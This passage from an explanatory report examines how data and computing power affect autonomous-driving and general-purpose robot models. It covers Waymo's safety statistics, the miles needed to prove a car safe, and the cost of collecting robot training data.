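where C is computing power, k and a are constants, and L∞ is a floor. A pure power law, without the floor, fitted noticeably worse.

With ten times the computing power, the best results came from making the model about 4.3 times as large and training it on about 2.8 times as many examples. These driving models were also about one-fiftieth the size of a language model trained with the same computing power, and they needed far more examples for their size. The researchers suspect this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model has to go through a great many examples of driving straight ahead to find enough interesting ones.

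Predicting what a human driver did next is an open-loop test, because the model's prediction doesn't affect what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, and each action affects what it faces next. A small steering error can put the car in a position that no human driver in the data was in, and the errors then build up. Many researchers therefore doubted that better open-loop scores would lead to better driving.

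Baniodeh and colleagues tested the models in 30-second simulated drives, chosen to be varied and interesting. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it got much further or much less far than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as the computing power used in training rose. This is good evidence that spending on data and chips improves driving. It is weaker evidence about rare situations, because the researchers counted all failures together, and copying the human driver is only a stand-in for driving safely. They also caution that their range of computing power was too narrow to show that failures in these simulations follow a power law. They don't know whether the floor comes from the unpredictability of traffic, or from the limits of their data and of the simplified description of the road that the models received.

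*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, was less encouraging. The researchers, several of whom worked at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, trained models on up to 4 million recorded examples, about 30,000 hours of driving. Open-loop error fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.188, so halving it would take about 40 times as much data. In closed-loop tests, scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising, but those for safety and comfort rose quickly at first and then slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. The researchers concluded that adding data indiscriminately would not improve driving indefinitely.

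The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Waymo's study used about 15 times as many hours of driving as the earlier one, and its curves also flatten. The earlier study had only 100 closed-loop scenes, so its safety scores are rough, and its models worked directly from camera and laser data, which is harder. Together, the studies suggest that scale improves driving overall, but by less and less.

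Zheng and colleagues also tried changing the mix of training data while keeping the total at 2 million examples. They added examples of two types of situation that their model handled badly, both involving side roads. Doubling the number of these examples cut the error in those situations by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling it cut the error by 22.8% to 32.9%. Under the study's power law, quadrupling the entire dataset would cut the average error by about 23%. A few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen examples therefore reduced the error in these situations about as much as millions of ordinary ones might have. But the researchers measured this only with the open-loop test, which had failed to track safety in their closed-loop results. The method also requires knowing which situations to look for, and that is difficult for ones as unusual as a pickup being towed backwards.

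Random collection is a poor way to discover such cases. Waymo's 447,000 hours cover 5.6 million miles. An event that happens once in 10 million miles has a 57% chance of not appearing in a random sample of that size. Of the 1,000 imaginary kinds of event above, about 570 would be missing, and most of the others would appear only once.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests what goes wrong inside a model trained on too few rare situations. The researchers trained driving models on up to about 80,000 short scenes from a public Waymo dataset. Models that imitated human drivers improved little beyond about 20,000 scenes. The researchers then used probes, simple programs that read information out of a model's internal numbers, to see where the model predicted other vehicles would go. Models trained on more data learned to ignore distant cars,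 but in near-collisions they still registered the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected the mistaken prediction inside the model, its plan usually became safer.

So the models could plan around a danger once they had recognised it, but they were weak at recognising it in time. A model can get through most traffic with a simple habit like following the car in front, which is almost never wrong in ordinary data. Jeon and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning in a simulator. In simulated tests it had far fewer collisions than the models trained by imitation, although it trained on at most 10,000 scenes.

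### Making the task smaller

Robotaxi companies limited the situations their software has to handle so that they could start before it could handle every road. Waymo first makes a detailed map of a city's lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, so the car has this information before its sensors detect the same features. In Germany, it planned to begin by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). A map makes a complicated junction much more predictable, but Waymo has to make a new one for each city and keep it up to date. Maps are least useful where something has just changed, as at roadworks.

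Waymo also opens each city in stages. In early September it began admitting people from its waiting lists in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone about six weeks later, along with San Antonio (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Even after a city opens to everyone, the cars stay inside a fixed area. In late October Waymo enlarged its areas in five markets by a total of nearly 250 square miles, about the size of Tesla's entire zone in Houston (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

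When something goes wrong, a company can again restrict where its cars drive. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began returning them at the end of July. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, down from 315,000 in June, then rose to 357,000 in September. Hubbard notes that the dip fits the timing of the pause, though summer demand may have contributed. If the pause was the cause, avoiding one type of road reduced Waymo's California rides by roughly a tenth.

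Remote workers deal with much of what is left. The car stops or slows down and sends a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and a worker answers or suggests a path while the software normally stays in control. Cars in California stopped for this 161,824 times in the third quarter, or once every 206 miles. If each stop took five minutes of a worker's time, an average of about six workers would have been busy at any moment to cover the whole state. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that it had around 70 such workers on duty at a time for its entire fleet, or roughly one for every 40 cars.

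The wages are therefore a small part of the cost of a ride. The bigger difficulty is that the cars stopped as often per mile in the third quarter as in the second, so the need for help grew with the miles driven, including those without passengers. Unless the software improves, a fleet ten times as large will need about ten times as many people. Waymo also has to keep enough of them ready for times when many cars need help at once, as happened in the San Francisco power cut.

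## How many miles it takes to show that a driverless car is safe

Before a company takes the driver out of a car, it has to judge whether the software is safe enough. Deaths matter most, but they are rare. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. It can therefore take years of driving to find out whether a change to a car's software saves lives, whereas a programmer can often test a change to code within minutes.

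### The arithmetic of rare failures

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles such a test needs. Their simplest case is a car that never fails during the test. Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the reliability per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then Rⁿ. A clean record is convincing only if a car with reliability R would rarely achieve it by luck. For confidence C, that chance has to fall to 1 − C:

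Rⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At the human death rate, ln(R) is about −0.0000000109. For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3, so the number of miles needed, n, is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. If one death occurred during the test, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to reach the same confidence, and after two deaths about 578 million.

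A clean record only shows that the death rate is below a ceiling. To estimate the rate itself, the developer has to count deaths, and a count of x varies by chance by roughly √x. For 95% confidence that the estimate is within a fraction δ of the true rate, the formulas are

x = (1.96/δ)² and n = x/λ

where λ is the number of deaths per mile. A precision of 20% takes 96 deaths, and at the human rate those take 8.8 billion miles.

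A safer car is harder to prove safe because the estimate still needs 96 deaths, and they take longer to occur. A car with a tenth of the human death rate would need about 88 billion miles. It is easier to show that a car is safer than human drivers, provided the difference is large. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes between one and two billion miles if the car's death rate is half the human rate, 11 billion if it is 20% lower, and 215 billion if it is 5% lower.

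Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they need far fewer miles:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

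Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars, which was larger than any they knew of. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026. At that pace, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months and 8.8 billion in about 42 years. Investment has therefore paid for a fleet big enough to measure some kinds of safety, but Waymo had to put the cars into service before it could measure them, and it needed other evidence to justify doing that.

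### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage and compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer that caused any injury. Those figures imply 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and about 183 injury crashes where they would have had about 1,024.

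The difference in injury crashes is too large to be luck. The percentage for serious crashes is less certain because there were only three. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

Deaths are much harder to judge. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would result in about three deaths over that distance (271.3 million × 1.09 / 100 million). At least two people died in crashes involving Waymo cars in these cities during the period. In January 2025 a car crashed at high speed into a Waymo stopped at a red light in San Francisco, and the pile-up killed one person, according to SegmentFault. The Waymo was empty (Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*). In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing for a turn, according to the company's federal filing in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA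 SGO crash report*. Another car then struck the rider and drove off (Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona*, 2025).

A third person died in August 2026, in Dallas, after a car knocked him into a Waymo (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026), but that was after June and outside the five cities. The Waymo isn't blamed in any of these accounts, but Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so both of the earlier deaths should be among its three serious crashes.

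Two deaths where the national rate predicts three is very weak evidence that a fleet is safer than the average driver, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have two or fewer about 43% of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths, and it doesn't report them separately.

Even the three expected deaths are only a rough guide. The national rate covers motorcycles, lorries, freeways and country roads as well as city streets. It also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It counts people killed, while a fleet's record counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars, so a collision between two cars appears in the records of both.

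Local figures lead to a different result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, or about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo had only two, but a fleet as dangerous as those human drivers would still have two or fewer about 6% of the time.

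### An independent count

The IIHS study mainly aimed to compare crashes of all severities. It covered 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Operators of driverless cars had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator in those years, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 736 crashes from all the companies, 159 met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver.

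Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers sorted the incidents. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo incidents in the sample would have given a rate of about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of police-reported crashes. But the 64 crashes they did count against Waymo include 39 that they marked only as "maybe" reportable, and without those the reduction would have been about 88%. They also did not adjust the human rate for crashes that drivers never reported.

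Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been about half the human rate.

The study still relied on Waymo for the mileage figures. Other companies don't publish comparable ones, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that their crash rates therefore can't be calculated.

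### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo's apparent safety advantage depends on the human crash rate used as the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study found 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which multiplies the police figures by about 1.5. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense areas generally have more crashes. The IIHS study averaged over a wider urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo's injury-crash rate was lower than the human rate in both comparisons, by 90% on its own benchmark and by 76% in the IIHS study.

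Waymo's safety improvement would appear much smaller against a national benchmark. Its cars have had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 13% below the 0.77 reported injuries per million miles across the country in 2013. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because Waymo's covers city streets while the national one covers all roads, and Waymo has to report every injury while human drivers often don't report theirs.

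Both comparisons leave out freeways, so they don't show how safe the freeway trips that Waymo now offers are. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes at low speed tend to do less harm, but the researchers couldn't adjust for this because they didn't have mileage broken down by speed limit. Waymo's benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, which puts Waymo at a disadvantage. Crash rates are higher late at night, and the share of driving that Waymo's fleet does then is about four times the average person's, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

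Empty cars also affect the injury count, because they have no occupants to be hurt. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less common than in its human benchmark.

Critics have asked for more evaluations that don't involve Waymo, as Quartz reported. Waymo worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent car models. A trade association of US insurers still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

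Some dangerous behaviour never appears in crash data. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that safety advocates have called Waymo's data incomplete. A Waymo that blocks an ambulance may do serious harm without touching anything. Waymo's recall filing for the school-bus violations listed no collisions, so the violations don't affect its crash rate. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when two other drivers collide while swerving around it.

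### Substitutes for miles

Kalra and Paddock suggested that developers add other methods to road testing, including simulation and tests of particular scenarios. One way to see what these can contribute is to split the risk by situation:

crashes per mile = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Here f is how often a kind of situation comes up per mile, and p is the chance that the car crashes when it does. A simulator can estimate p by running the same situation thousands of times, but f has to come from data on real roads. The sum leaves out any situation that nobody has thought of, however dangerous it is.

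Replaying real crashes is one way to estimate p. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the human drivers (Hawkins, in *Waymo simulated real-world crashes to prove its self-driving cars can prevent deaths*). The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo has also compared its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger, a tougher standard than the average driver.

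A replay is useful only if the simulated car sees and brakes as the real one would. Developers can check this by staging some of the same situations on a closed track. How other people would have reacted is harder to check. For example, a driver who hit a slow car might have stopped in time if that car had moved away sooner. Replays of human crashes test the software in situations that people handle badly, but it may fail in others, such as the backwards-towed pickup in Phoenix.

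A generated driving world creates new events instead of replaying old ones. A neural network trained on recorded driving produces the scene moment by moment, including what the car's cameras and laser sensors would detect, and changes it in response to what the car does. In February 2026 Waymo described a simulator of this kind, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 model. Developers can use it to create situations their cars have seldom or never recorded, such as floods or animals on the road.

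A generated scene can look convincing to a person and still mislead the software. To check for this, a developer can set aside recordings of some real drives, generate matching scenes, and test whether the car detects the same objects, brakes at the same moments and fails about equally often in both. This check works least well for the rarest events because there are few real recordings to compare against, yet those are the events for which generated scenes would be most useful. In May 2026, for example, Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because the software could slow down for standing water on a faster road and then drive into it (NHTSA, 2026). Practice in generated floods would help only if the simulated water looked like real water to the sensors and affected the car the same way.

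Near misses are another substitute, because they happen far more often than crashes. A common measure is the time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car is 20 metres behind another and gaining on it by 10 metres per second, the time to collision is two seconds. A developer can count how often it drops below some limit and estimate

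crash rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss becomes a crash

If near misses are 1,000 times as common as crashes, a developer can measure their rate with about a thousandth of the driving. But estimating the crash rate also requires the ratio of crashes to near misses, and a figure from human drivers may not apply to software. Software may react faster, so that fewer close calls end in a crash. It may also fail to detect a pedestrian, and so not brake or swerve. Checking the ratio takes real crashes, and fatal ones are rare, so near misses are better evidence about minor collisions than about deaths.

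A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into a structured argument. Waymo's safety case claims that its service poses no unreasonable risk. Before releasing new software, the company breaks down the possible hazards, sets criteria for what is acceptable, and collects evidence on each. The argument can fail if the list of hazards is incomplete, or if software can meet the criteria and still drive badly. After release, Waymo uses its crash record to check this process. The low injury rate is good evidence that the process works for common kinds of crash. However, the school-bus violations are evidence of a gap, because software that had passed the process broke a well-known traffic law.

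### What a software update does to old evidence

Many versions of Waymo's software drove its 271.3 million miles, and the next version will start with none. Waymo combines their records because each version's record alone would include too few crashes to support firm conclusions.

If a version stays in use for six weeks and drives 24 million miles, it would have about 16 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate, compared with about 90 for human drivers under Waymo's benchmark. That gap is large enough to show that the new version is still safer than human drivers. But if the update made injury crashes 20% more common, the expected number would rise only from 16 to 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, an 80% chance of detecting that change would take about 277 million miles, slightly more than Waymo had driven in all five cities by June 2026.

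Old miles still count for something if the new version behaves much like the old one. A simple way to express this is

effective miles = new miles + w × old miles

where w is between 0 and 1. If an update only changes how the car responds to one kind of sign, w may be close to 1 for most crashes. If the company replaces the model that predicts what other drivers will do, w could be much lower. At w = 0.1, Waymo's record would be worth about 27 million miles, which is enough to say something about injuries but almost nothing about deaths. Nobody can read w off the road data. Engineers have to estimate it by running both versions through the same simulated situations, so the value of the old miles depends partly on the quality of the simulator.

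Even a fix for one known fault can be hard to confirm. Waymo said that all its cars had its school-bus correction by November 17, 2025. On November 6, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after the fix.

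## General-purpose robots: data that has to be made by hand

Robotaxi developers get more recordings to learn from with every trip. General-purpose robots do so little paid work that their developers have to make most of the data themselves, usually by paying people to act out each task. These developers are well funded. Venture investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robot companies in 2026 by late November, more than double the full-year record set in 2025, according to figures from the data firm Dealroom reported in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

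### Robots shipped and work done

Shipments are growing quickly too. Companies shipped roughly 15,000 humanoids in 2025, and Chinese firms made nearly 90% of them, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026). Gasgoo's *Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter Factories?* (2026) cites a Counterpoint Research count of more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. About a third of those robots went into entertainment and performances, and 27% into research and data production. Manufacturing took 12.8% and warehouses and logistics 4.9%, together about 3,900 robots.

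Robots deployed in factories may still get little done. Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, began working with car factories in 2024. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, says its robots there do only simple assembly, work less efficiently than people and need retraining for each new task. Investors valued the company at 61 billion yuan when it listed in August 2026, and at 244 billion within a week. That month, a humanoid called Tiangong ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. But running on a flat track repeats one motion, while most useful work involves handling objects that vary from moment to moment.

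Digit, made by the US company Agility Robotics, is one of the better-documented robots in paid work. Beer (2026), an investor, reports in *AI Is Getting a Body* that Digit has worked eight-hour shifts at a bearing plant in South Carolina since early 2025 and has moved more than 100,000 bins at a warehouse in Georgia. At two bins a minute, 100,000 bins would take about 830 hours, or about five months at one shift per weekday.

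In its investor materials, Agility assumes that a customer pays about $8,500 a month for a robot and about $30 an hour for human labour. At those rates, the robot has to replace 283 hours of human work a month, or about 1.6 full-time jobs, to pay for itself. On a single daily shift, it would cost more than the person it replaced even if it worked just as fast. Beer treats Agility's figures with caution because the company is preparing to sell shares to the public.

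Car factories seemed a promising place to start, because they are more orderly than homes and still rely on people for final assembly. BMW tried humanoids in the United States, and Geely, Xiaomi, Changan and GAC announced trials in China. *China's Automakers Scale Back Humanoid Robot Ambitions as Reality Bites* (An, Zhai and Ding, 2026) reports that the carmakers have since taken the robots off their production lines. The robots cost too much, worked slowly and inaccurately, and wore out fast. Carmakers are now looking at easier jobs, such as sorting parts. A manager at Geely pointed out that an ordinary industrial arm that lifts 270 kilograms costs a fraction as much as a humanoid and runs for 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, which is at least nine years of continuous use.

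Results reported only four months earlier had sounded much better. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reported that Xiaomi's humanoids succeeded 98% of the time at a nut-fitting station, one percentage point behind people. But if people succeed 99% of the time, the robots fail twice as often. The success rate also doesn't show how fast the robots work or how soon their joints wear out.

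Carmakers have retreated from using humanoids much more than from developing them. An and colleagues report that XPeng raised its robot budget from 10 billion yuan to 50 billion, and *Chinese NEV makers charge into robotics as new growth frontier* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that XPeng's robotics unit took in over $900 million from outside investors. In October, *China's automakers pursue three humanoid robot strategies* (Liao, 2026) still described the industry as speeding up its expansion into humanoids, helped by parts and suppliers it already has for electric cars. A carmaker can hope to sell robots to others even if they aren't yet worth using in its own factory.

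### How a vision-language-action model works

Many of the newest general-purpose robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. A well-documented example is π0.7, from the US startup Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026).

The developers start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from the internet to connect pictures with words. It can recognise a mug and knows what "put the mug in the sink" means, but it has never moved anything. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, each of which pairs what the cameras and joints registered with the movements that followed. Training adjusts the model to maximise the average of

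log P(a | o, c)

where a is the recorded movement over the next moment, o is the recent camera images and joint positions, c is the instruction, and P is the probability that the model gives to that movement. Put simply, the model learns to do what the robot in the recording did.

When π0.7 runs, it receives up to four camera views, including one from each wrist, and up to six earlier frames from each view. A smaller network attached to the main model then refines random numbers over five rounds into a 50-step plan, which covers one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps and then gets a new plan, so it can respond if the mug slips.

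The instruction can also include a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. A separate model, trained on web images and videos as well as robot recordings, generates that picture. A picture of the gripper on the handle shows the robot how to grip it, which the words "open the fridge door" don't specify.

### What text and video leave out

Language models could learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the stock of good, accessible text is around 300 trillion tokens, according to estimates cited in *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). There is no comparable public stock of robot data, because hardly anyone had a reason to record how a machine's joints moved as it folded a towel.

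Video shows the towel and the hands, but it doesn't contain the motor commands. A camera also flattens the scene, so a program has to work out how far away each finger was. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg notes that being off by less than a millimetre can make the difference between carrying a glass of water and dropping it. Video also doesn't record how hard the hand squeezed, so picking up an egg looks much like picking up a golf ball.

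Recordings from robots include joint positions but often leave out touch as well. π0.7 receives only camera images and joint positions, so it has to infer from the images whether its grip is firm. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, according to Newman (2026) in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*. Some companies have fitted thousands into a robotic fingertip, but none has made such tiny sensors tough enough for heavy use.

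### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg (2025) estimated the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of recordings from remotely operated robots reported at the time held about one year of data, which had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much robot data would take another 100,000 years.

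A hundred thousand years is about 876 million hours. If 10,000 operators each recorded 2,000 hours a year, they would produce 20 million hours a year and reach that total in about 44 years. A million robots working 20 hours a day would record 20 million hours every day and reach it in about 44 days.

Paying the operators $20 an hour would cost about $17.5 billion, roughly one and a half times what venture investors put into humanoids in the first eleven months of 2026. That excludes the cost of the robots and of unusable recordings. The total would still be small next to the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing power. Finishing in a year would take about 438,000 operators, each with a robot or at least a pair of robot arms. Money could therefore close the gap in principle, but someone would first have to build the machines and organise a workforce the size of a large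 city's.

The estimate's biggest assumption is how much data a robot needs. At 250 words a minute, 876 million hours of reading is about 13 trillion words, in line with the tens of trillions of tokens that Potter gives for today's largest models. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take the same reader only about 1,700 years. If a useful robot needed no more than 1,700 years of data, 10,000 operators could record it in nine months. Nobody knows which figure is closer to what a robot needs, and an hour of reading may teach a model more or less than an hour of handling objects.

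Goldberg's figure also compares robot data with everything a vision-language model has learned, as if robots had to start from nothing. Vision-language-action models inherit much of that knowledge, so they don't need robot recordings to learn what a mug is. It is uncertain how much robot data this saves, because the inherited knowledge is mostly about recognising things and includes very little about moving them.

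Data collection has already sped up. The startup Generalist reported 270,000 hours of recordings in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* and half a million hours, or 57 years, in *GEN-1* five months later. If it kept adding 46,000 hours a month, it would reach 876 million in about 1,600 years. That is still impractically long, but a small fraction of 100,000 years. The comparison is loose because Generalist collects data from people wearing a recording device, while Goldberg was counting recordings of robots.

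### Useful robots need data that only useful robots produce

Working robots would be the cheapest source of data, because customers would pay for every hour. But customers won't pay for a robot until it is useful, and for most tasks it can't become useful without the data. One way around this is to sell a robot that people operate remotely when it can't do a task on its own. The 1X Neo, a $20,000 home robot, still needs a remote operator for most tasks, so if the company keeps the recordings, its customers are helping to pay for its training data.

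Goldberg recommends starting with a narrow job that a robot can do well enough to sell. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, makes machines that sort packages. The packages vary, but the task and surroundings stay almost the same, and conventional engineering handles the parts that learning can't yet do reliably. In four years the machines sorted over 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, which Ambi used to help develop a machine that stacks packages. The sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help. The totals work out to about 520 packages an hour, so three drops an hour would mean a success rate of roughly 99.4%.

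Fleets like this can produce a lot of data. If the 3,900 or so humanoids that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 each worked 4,000 hours a year, they would record almost 16 million hours, not far short of the 10,000 operators' total. But most of those hours would show the same few movements, and moving 100,000 bins teaches a robot very little about handling shirts. Thousands of conventional robots already work around the clock in industry, and Goldberg explains that companies save little of their data partly because a welding arm does the same thing all day.

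### Ways of buying robot data

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera footage and the movement of every joint. The recording fits the robot exactly because the robot made the movements. But each hour of recording requires an hour of work from both a robot and a person. Potter explains that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy. Potter also says that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. If developers keep one hour in three, an operator paid $20 an hour costs $60 per usable hour.

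Wearable recorders let people collect training data without a robot. Generalist's "data hands" are pincers that people wear while they do manual tasks, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. They record small movements along with video, and people can use them in ordinary homes and workplaces. Pincers resemble a robot's gripper more than bare fingers do. Other companies give people gloves and goggles. The recordings still come from a human arm, which may reach places the robot's arm can't.

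Video of people is the most plentiful source. Goldberg puts YouTube at about 35,000 years of footage, but much of it shows no one handling anything, and exact finger movements are hard to extract from the rest. Developers can get clearer views with a camera worn on the worker's head. *EgoScale*, a 2026 study, trained a model on 20,000 hours of this first-person video, then trained it further for robots.

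Labs can share the cost of collecting data by pooling recordings they have already made. Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collection, combined data from many labs and different robots. The drawback is that the same instruction can require quite different movements from a short arm and a long one. For π0.7, Physical Intelligence used its own demonstrations, recordings of its robots working alone, open datasets, and videos of people.

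| Method | Main cost of an hour | Largest volume mentioned here | Match to the robot's own movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | An operator and a robot | About 1 year, as of August 2025 | Exact, but often without touch |
| Wearable recorders | A worker and a device | About 57 years | Close if the device resembles the gripper |
| Video of people | Almost nothing if it exists, a worker and a camera if not | About 35,000 years on YouTube, much of it irrelevant | Loose |
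| Pooled datasets | Sorting and converting the files | Whatever labs have recorded and shared | Exact only for the original robot |
| Working fleets | Little, once customers pay for the work | 22 years at Ambi | Exact, but for few tasks |

Robots can also learn by trial and error, in the real world or in simulation, but simulated contact between objects is still too inaccurate for much of this work.

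### What the newest models can do

Physical Intelligence's earlier models often needed further training on each difficult task. π0.7 makes espresso, folds laundry and builds boxes without that extra training. Ai and colleagues found that it roughly matched versions of the previous model that the company had specialised for each task, and that it folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour than those versions did.

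The researchers tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data. They ran 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions in sequence, such as tidying things away or cleaning up a spill. π0.7 followed clearly more of the instructions than its predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6. It could also follow instructions that contradicted its training data, which always showed rubbish going in the bin and dishes in a tub. π0.7 could swap the two when told to, while the older models tended to repeat the pattern in the data.

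The strongest result came from running the model on a pair of large industrial arms that had never been used to fold laundry. Most of the folding data came from much smaller, lighter arms. The model folded a shirt successfully in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who had also never folded a shirt with the industrial arms. Such transfer could lower the cost of data, because companies could record on cheap, light robots and use the trained model on expensive, heavy ones. But the operators would probably have improved with practice, so the result doesn't show that the model folds as well as someone trained to do the task with those arms.

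π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. It succeeds 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. At 80% per task, a robot that attempted five new tasks in a row would complete all of them about one time in three.

It is hard to tell how much π0.7's new tasks differ from its training data, because the dataset is so large and varied that even its owners can't be sure what is missing from it. With a person coaching it step by step, the model could load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task Physical Intelligence had not recorded for it. Ai and colleagues note that the model had seen similar appliances in human video and outside datasets. *Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* reports that the company later found a small amount of relevant training data, which could account for the success.

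Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models also learn from human demonstrations. According to the same report, they can manage even complicated jobs that were covered in training, but will very probably fail at a job that wasn't. That assessment is harsher than π0.7's 60% to 80% suggests, though the two may refer to different degrees of novelty.

Generalist's GEN-1 has reached 99% reliability, but the company accepts that some jobs need more, according to The Robot Report. A robot that folds one box a minute with 99% success fails about once every 100 minutes. In a warehouse, one person could easily look after several such robots. In a home, someone would have to deal with each failure, which might be a broken glass instead of a crooked box.

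### Whether more data will be enough

In announcing GEN-0, Generalist claimed that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data" and reported a scaling law: the model's error in predicting the next movement falls predictably as the number of recordings grows. But Generalist sells this approach, and predicting recorded movements is an open-loop test. The same kind of test proved an unreliable guide to safety in driving.

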